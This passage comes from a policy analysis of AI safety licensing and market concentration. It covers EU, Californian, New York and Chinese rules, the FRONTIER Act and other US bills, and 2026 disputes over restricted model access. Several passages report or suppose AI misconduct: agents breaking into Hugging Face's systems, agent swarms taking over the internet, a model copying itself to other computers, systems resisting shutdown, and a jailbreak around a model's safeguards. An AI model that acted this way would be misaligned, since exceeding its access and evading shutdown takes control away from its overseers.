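The leading position has been less secure than the theory might suggest. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and a year later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place. High training costs evidently keep out most companies, but not every newcomer with a rich backer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released an open-weight model in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests.

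An index of market share can miss this kind of rivalry. If three labs each hold a third of the market, the HHI is about 3,333 whether they trade the lead every few months or one of them stays ahead for a decade. The difference matters to the critics' argument because a lab that expects to lose its lead within months has little time to turn it into a permanent advantage.

Safety licensing can't have caused the concentration among frontier AI labs, because the United States, where most of the leading labs are based, has never required a licence to train a model. But export controls, privacy law and copyright have all affected who can get chips and data. The market before licensing is therefore a useful baseline for judging the effects of licensing, but it doesn't show how concentrated the industry would be without any government influence.

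Future rules could still add to this baseline concentration. Vipra and Korinek warn that compliance burdens can entrench monopolies. They note that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has held up the GDPR as a template for regulating AI, and that some analysts suspect he likes it because large companies can comply more easily. Yet they still want regulators to treat the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and access, because the market is too concentrated for competition alone to discipline them.

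A new safety rule would probably increase concentration more among developers just behind the frontier than among those at it. The top developers are already few and can afford the tests. The competitors a few months behind them are more numerous and have less money, and several publish their weights. A law that covered only the most capable models of the day would not apply to these competitors, but one with a fixed threshold would apply as soon as their models reached it, which would take months at the current pace.

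### If AI speeds up AI research

All these figures cover a period when people did most of the research. Vipra and Korinek thought that models able to improve themselves, even incrementally, could change the market's dynamics entirely. In their view, progress would become rapid and sustained, and incumbents could keep a lasting advantage only by investing even more heavily in research, production and distribution at the same time.

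Whether this widened the gap would depend partly on what was holding the followers back. If they mainly lack skilled researchers, AI that does research could help them, because they could rent or download expertise they could not have hired. Vipra and Korinek expected automation to reduce the demand for engineers behind the frontier. If followers mainly lack chips, AI that does research would favour the leader. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so the company with the most computing power would also have the most automated researchers.

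It would also depend on whether the leader sold its best model. A lab that kept its strongest system for its own research would gain from it for months before anyone else could buy access. Followers can try to learn from a released model by training their own on its answers. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 when they used ChatGPT's output to turn a small Meta model into Alpaca. Later research found that such imitations did well on general queries but lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models. Anthropic's abandoned policy on suspected imitators shows that a leader may also try to stop imitation.

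Safety rules could narrow or widen the gap between labs. Amodei proposes a wait before a new model helps to improve its successors. If the wait were 90 days, a lab four months ahead could lose up to three-quarters of its lead, provided that its rivals' models were still too weak to trigger the rule. Once a rival built an equally capable model, it would have to wait too and would lose the time it had gained. A delay for everyone would therefore mostly preserve the labs' order, while a delay that ended for the followers once the leader had shown how to build such models safely would bring the labs closer together. A licence that allowed only a few labs to automate their research could make the gap much wider than it would have been without any rule.

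### How well the comparisons fit AI

On this evidence, the third premise is most convincing when applied to rules that let officials limit the number of developers, or whose costs or delays fall on the companies just behind the frontier. It is least convincing when applied to safety tests that cover only developers already spending billions. The GDPR studies suggest that regulation can affect smaller firms quickly, but the size and duration of those effects remain uncertain.

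The premise is about control rather than sales, so even a reliable estimate of the effect on market shares would not settle it. Google gained share in online advertising after the GDPR but gained no power to ignore regulators, who fined it €100 million in December 2020. Regulation protected the big American airlines for four decades, but Congress was still able to remove that protection. Both examples suggest that a company with a protected market is still far from having power over the state. But neither Google nor the airlines had a technology that could replace soldiers and officials, so the examples are weak evidence about a company that did.

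The studies also leave out much of what an AI safety rule would be for. None of them covers an industry where people thought that admitting the wrong competitor could kill everyone. Janßen and colleagues calculated what app users lost but did not count the privacy benefits. Djankov and colleagues looked for public benefits and found none, but they studied ordinary businesses, where a bad newcomer might sell shoddy goods or pollute a river.

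For the same reason, it may not be possible to correct bad AI rules after seeing their effects. Congress regulated the airlines for forty years before it decided that the rules were too strict and repealed them. A legislature might never get the chance to tighten AI laws that were too lenient, and it could lose the power to repeal overly strict ones if the people they favoured no longer answered to it.

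## What AI safety laws and bills require, and of whom

In early December 2026, American law still let developers train and release frontier models without permission. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. Bills before Congress would add outside audits and let officials stop a dangerous model, and other proposals would license every AI company or ban the most advanced systems. China already requires approval, but only for services offered to the public.

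### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every developer must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Most must also document how they built the model, although open-weight developers are largely exempt. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. The exemption for open-weight developers does not apply to models above that threshold.

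A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval. The Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Penalties can be up to $1 million per violation. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute,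 a public computing cluster that could widen access to AI research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds and duties to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which summarizes a federal bill, describes Illinois' SB 315 as closely related to both laws.

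California has also passed SB 813, which concerns private bodies that verify developers' safety measures. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, certification was voluntary and gave developers who obtained it some protection from lawsuits. A voluntary certificate does not legally exclude any developer, but it could still favour large ones if customers came to insist on it.

California's and New York's transparency laws let officials fine a developer but not block its model. In October 2026, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that California should also be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

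Laws this light give officials little power over who may build AI, and they may not reduce existential risk much either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 in addition to the safety policy it already had.

### China's approval system

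Since August 2023, China has required companies to file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Officials test the service and can reject the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". The model must decline at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

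The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, so prior approval does not have to leave an industry with only a few suppliers. The count overstates competition at the frontier, because it includes many specialised chatbots and companies can build several services on the same open-weight model. Far fewer Chinese companies train their own leading models, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and several others have kept competing under the system.

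Licensing meant to prevent catastrophe might reduce the number of suppliers more than the Chinese rules do. The Chinese tests are published and fairly cheap, whereas testing whether a model could help to make a pathogen takes rare expertise, and an official who feared a pandemic would have good reason to refuse a license in doubtful cases. The Chinese rules also exempt research and internal use, so they would not catch a model that escaped control before release.

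For dystopia risk, the number of suppliers matters less than the state's control over them. Hundreds of services compete for Chinese users, but one agency decides what all of them may say about the government. A licensing system can therefore concentrate power in the state even if the market stays competitive.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Washington is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was introduced on 23 July and has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members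 take their seats in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The July text divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
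| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed auditor for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditor reports to the company and the Department of Commerce at least every six months. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the auditor then has a week to say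 whether the company's plan is enough.

An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk from a model must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, but not the auditor, can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in the argument about extinction. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, if a frontier model helped with a weapon, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Officials could therefore use their emergency powers against dangers far smaller than existential risks.

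The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. One set of rules would be cheaper for a small developer to follow than several. But states could not pass stricter rules of this kind if the federal office proved weak or captured. Their attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would override only less strict state laws.

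### Other American proposals

Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress, a judge would decide whether to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could ask for a block, and only from a federal court in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and the harm as large as in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. Under the framework on which Anthropic based the draft, the rules would cover companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

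Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for broader government powers. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that his essay of 30 November would also let regulators block training and internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Only frontier companies would have to comply. They would assess each new model when they began to train it or use it internally, and the compulsory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

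Amodei would base the strictest limits on a model's capabilities instead of capping the computing power used to train it. A qualified agency would choose the capability levels, and he suggests no figures. These limits would match the danger more closely than a cap on computing power. They would also give the agency more discretion, because experts can disagree about what a model can do, while anyone with the training records can calculate the computing power used.

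He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they followed the rules. Anthropic's draft from earlier in the month would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, so the company's exact position on state laws is unsettled.

Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes much further, requiring every AI company to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. It is a published framework, not yet a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new authority. High-risk systems would need further approval before release, and federal inspectors could directly order an emergency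 shutdown.

Jayapal's proposal comes closest of all to the licensing that Howard feared. Congress could punish a company for its politics when its charter came up for renewal. But the framework would also limit corporate concentration more directly than any of the others. A chartered company could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network. Google would have to break itself up to comply. The framework's effect would depend heavily on which companies count as an "AI company", a term it does not define.

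The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence for everyone. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that exist today, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. If a model had to meet them all, developers and officials would argue over whether it met the last one. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, reportedly plans another bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

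Crowell & Moring also describe the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu intends to promote. It would require the companies it covers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The Secretary could use this power after the harm had begun, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act in advance.

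| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Type | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Disclosure and self-assessment | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | No official |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure | No official |
| China's filing rules | In force | Prior permission for public services | Cyberspace Administration |
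| FRONTIER Act | In committee, being rewritten | Disclosure and audit | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Disclosure and audit | A federal judge |
| Jayapal's charters | Framework only | Prior permission | Congress, a new authority or inspectors |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced | Ban and pause | Congress, through the ban itself |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Planned for the new Congress | Duty to keep an off switch | Secretary of Homeland Security |

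### Who would pay

A fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for small companies, but most of these rules exempt them from the expensive duties. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. If licensed auditors and the related paperwork cost it $20 million a year, its spending would rise by about 0.6%. The same cost would add 6% to the spending of a developer that had just entered the large tier, at an average of $333 million a year, but that developer would not need a licensed auditor.

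Even the lowest tier excludes nearly all start-ups. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Reaching the European threshold costs about $14 million, and the AI Act has no revenue test to exempt a small company that crosses it. The cost argument is therefore stronger against the European law than against the American ones, though a developer that can spend $14 million on one training run is already well funded.

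Growing companies will cross the thresholds, but usually after they have become rich. For example, a developer that has spent $500 million, $1 billion and $2 billion on AI in the last three years, and keeps doubling its spending, would reach the $10 billion threshold within two more years. By then it would be spending about $8 billion a year, and a few audits would be unlikely to deter it from growing.

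The computing threshold is more likely to cover small developers as prices fall. If computing halved in price every two years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after four years. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them but never lower them. This would protect small developers from a regulator that wanted to control more companies. But if better methods let someone build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, officials could not extend the rules to cover it without a new act of Congress.

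The bill's wording may unintentionally cover some small companies. It counts the computing operations used in both a model's original training and any later modification. On a strict reading, a start-up that spent $10,000 adapting someone else's open-weight frontier model would therefore have trained a frontier model itself, and would have to report incidents to the government. The bill requires officials to define which modifications are substantial, but that would not clearly settle who counts as a developer.

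Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from the burden. One reason may be that a customer, such as a bank, could demand the same paperwork from a start-up as from OpenAI, even if the law exempted the start-up. Baker Botts expects the proposed rules on testing, security and incident reporting to shape contracts, and advises companies that buy AI to raise these matters with their suppliers.

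The exemptions also create a gap in safety. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs both high spending and revenue above $50 million. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could spend billions on a frontier model, use it only internally and never have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. It would resemble the secretive owner of an unfiltered model whom Howard fears. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company because it applies to developers with either high revenue or high research spending.

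### Too few auditors

Rules that spare small developers can still create a bottleneck if hardly anyone is qualified to audit the large ones. An auditor of frontier models needs secure facilities and specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning. The most experienced people often work for the companies under review. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to prove their independence from the AI industry, which would worsen the shortage in the short run.

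Both sides recognise that there may be too few qualified evaluators. Amodei wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to models. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report every year on how many licensed organisations exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. The opinion newsletter amuse calls this review useful but late, because the duty to hire an auditor could begin before there were enough of them. It argues that the shortage could work like a ban if only a few organisations qualify and each takes months to schedule an assessment.

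For the FRONTIER Act, this probably overstates the danger. If six developers reached the top tier, they would need at least twelve regular assessments a year between them, which two or three well-staffed organisations might manage. The licensed auditors would assess a company continuously instead of approving each model before its release, so a late report would not by itself keep a product off the market. The newsletter says that a company with $5 billion in revenue could keep an auditor on retainer while a lab of 12 engineers could not, but it acknowledges that the bill would not require the small lab to hire a licensed auditor.

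A shortage of testers would do more harm under Jayapal's framework or Amodei's compulsory tests, because developers might have to wait for a model's results. The biggest labs could reserve testers years ahead, and a newcomer might run out of money while waiting. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government review of the most advanced models because he considers outside audits insufficient, but a government agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

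Scarcity would also affect how strict auditors were. If only two existed, the Department of Commerce would hesitate to revoke a lenient one's licence. But the FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke an auditor's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Auditors would so have good reason to report every doubt. The bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which might persuade more organisations to apply but would leave victims with little recourse against a careless auditor.

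### Emergency orders and official discretion

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act have no revenue or spending threshold, so the Secretary of Commerce could stop any frontier developer. If the Secretary serves an order without warning, saying the danger leaves no time for one, the developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing, but also chooses who conducts it.

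This first order is provisional and expires after 45 days at most. Courts cannot review it until the Secretary replaces it with a final order, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for six weeks and let the order lapse without a judge ever deciding whether the danger had been real. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but a small developer might have lost its investors by the time the order lapsed.

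A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by finding each time that the danger is imminent. Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

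The bill also limits the executive. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders, and lift an order once the danger has passed. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be an improvement on present law for critics who worry that the executive can already penalise AI companies without a specific statute.

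Much would still depend on one or two people. The Secretary would appoint the head of the new office for AI security, without the presidential nomination and Senate confirmation that an under secretary normally needs. The Secretary would have to consult this official about emergency orders but could ignore the advice. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the decisions that the bill leaves to that office, including who may work as an auditor, when an auditor loses its licence and which changes to a model count as substantial. Auditors and officials would also have wide discretion in applying the bill's basic test, which is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

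Two other provisions bear on the risk of dystopia. An emergency order can restrict some people's or groups' use of a model but not others'. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. In principle, a Secretary could therefore deny the public a powerful model while government agencies kept using it. That might be sensible for a few weeks if the model could design pathogens and the agencies were working on a defence. But if the order were renewed repeatedly, the government could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI, and the only check would be a deferential court.

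Anthropic's draft guards against this better, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. That requirement would also delay the government's response. American courts can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge would have to understand a technical danger very quickly, and even a few hours might be too long if the model was already copying itself to other computers.

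## Restricted releases, government intervention and slowdowns in 2026

In 2026, American companies and officials restricted who could use the strongest AI models, even without a licensing law. Developers chose which customers could use some models, two government departments used older laws against Anthropic, and the leading companies discussed slowing down together. These cases are the best evidence so far on the critics' third premise because they show who controls access to AI when there is no such law.

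### Companies that picked their users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the company first limited it to key partners "to secure the world's most critical software". The partners joined a consortium called Project Glasswing and used the model to find weaknesses in important systems. They included Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

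Anthropic chose these users because they built or defended important software. That makes sense for security, but it favours organisations that are already large. A small company selling a password manager could not use Mythos to find its own bugs, while a bigger competitor inside the consortium could. Anthropic relied only on a seller's ordinary freedom to choose its customers, so it did not have to give the small company an explanation or a way to appeal.

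AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, which argued that the consortium might break American antitrust law and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. The danger from Mythos was probably real, since the government soon treated it as a matter of national security. But exclusive access is no less valuable to the companies that have it when the danger is real.

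In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Selected organisations used the full model and everyone else used a filtered one, a split resembling Howard's "haves" and "have-nots". Other developers later restricted access too. OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyberattack functions for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses such requests. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

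No law required these restrictions, so a safety rule requiring developers to impose them would add little to the concentration of power. A rule could even reduce it by requiring companies to publish their criteria and hear complaints from those they turned away. The restrictions also did not give anyone the kind of power the first premise describes. Anthropic lost control over who could use its own models within weeks of releasing Fable.

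### The Commerce Department's export order

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. He used an "is informed" letter, which imposes export controls on a named company without a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the use of such controls on AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

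The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

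Lutnick relied mainly on a 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. But he did not explain why the danger required an immediate worldwide restriction.

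CNN traced the order to a warning from Amazon. The company had found what the government called a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it seems unlikely that Amazon was trying to damage a rival.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations that run or defend US critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve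 Fable 5". No statute required his approval to release a model in the United States, but Anthropic needed it in practice for those 18 days.

The order also led to longer-term commitments from Anthropic. In his second letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said the company had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The quoted terms don't cover what happens if the two sides disagree about a future release, so Anthropic might reasonably fear another order.

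Few people could have stopped Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic could apply for licences, negotiate or try a constitutional claim, and it chose to negotiate. Its customers had no formal part in the process. Members of Congress asked about the order's legal basis in a letter that had no power to lift it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

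The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Developers had seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, so they had good reason to treat such a request as an instruction.

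These events partly support the second premise, because an official who controls access to frontier AI for security reasons can decide which organisations get it first and can win influence over later models. But they weaken the third premise, because Lutnick did all this without a safety law. A statute with published criteria and a prompt hearing before a judge would have given him less discretion. Anthropic asked for a similar process during the dispute. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

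A new statute would help only if officials could not bypass it. The FRONTIER Act would stop other officials from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a Secretary of Commerce might still restrict it through an export order by saying the order concerned foreign spies. Congress would then have created a second way to block models and left the first in place.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

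Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the Pentagon had flagged the company as a supply chain risk before the export order. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

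When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits in February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems. It threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the department. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

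This time Anthropic could appeal, and it sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably broken the law by punishing the company for its public criticism. The department had also used a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under that law before an appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained barred from Pentagon contracts that spring, although other agencies could use Claude again.

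Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before leaving the White House, called Hegseth's action attempted corporate murder. He accepted that the department could cancel a contract if it disliked the terms, but objected to it trying to ruin the supplier for refusing to change them.

In March 2026 the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cautioned supporters of safety rules on his website that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threat to national security" are so vague that an authoritarian government could use them to control AI companies. For example, officials could call a model dangerous because it refused to help them watch political opponents. A law intended to keep AI under human control would then help the government remove one of the few obstacles to mass surveillance.

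Precise drafting answers part of Patel's objection, because officials would find it much harder to claim that a chatbot's opinions have killed 50 people than that they threaten national security. But officials must still use judgement under any law that lets them act before the harm occurs, since they have to predict it. Patel's opponents can also point out that Hegseth and Lutnick acted against companies without needing a safety law. Rejecting safety laws would therefore not protect companies from a hostile government, but that is a poor reason to give such a government another power.

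The dispute also suggests that taking power away from the big companies does not always disperse it. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance partly because few other suppliers had models as good. If the department could have downloaded an equally good model, its refusal would have mattered much less. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the announcement, so a concentrated market does not guarantee that any company will hold out for long.

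### Amodei's proposal and antitrust law

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed that companies could not reliably control their agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

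He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
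2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The second step raises antitrust problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, including bare agreements to limit output. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. If two labs promised each other not to train a stronger model until 2028, a court might put the promise in the first group, and a safety justification would then probably not make it legal. If the labs paid for safety research together but each set its own timetable, a court would be much more likely to weigh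 the benefits against the harms.

Amodei wrote in a footnote that some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Felstead (2026) had already examined the legal obstacles in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Companies also had no official guidelines to consult, because in December 2024 the government had withdrawn its general guidance on cooperation between competitors.

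### Sacks' charge of a cartel

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, answered Amodei and Altman the next day in a post quoted by Townhall (2026). "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, and if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down. He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", or that they needed evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. If they insisted on regulation before slowing down, he would take the proposal as a bid for regulatory capture.

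According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared a proposed federal testing body to the DMV, where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won.

Sacks is right that a company can delay its own models without permission, but the usual reply is that its rivals would carry on. In July, more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement saying that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported. Amodei also prefers regulating all American frontier companies to a private deal because, as he wrote in September, regulation "covers even those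 who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Sacks also argued that companies already have a reason to be careful because victims of a cyberattack could sue them. In his November essay, Amodei agreed that liability should remain but called it insufficient. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If an AI system caused $5 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

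His complaint about the evaluators is harder to dismiss. Amodei gave METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, as his example of a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. It also reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but an evaluator that Anthropic pays directly has an even more obvious reason to please the company. A public body could pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, so that no company could choose or dismiss its own.

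Some critics inferred the plan's effects from who would benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) said that the gap between open and closed models "closes on its own unless Washington keeps it open", but the gap is not closing if open models stay about four months behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing is dangerous but objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown would protect Anthropic.

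### What the antitrust officials said

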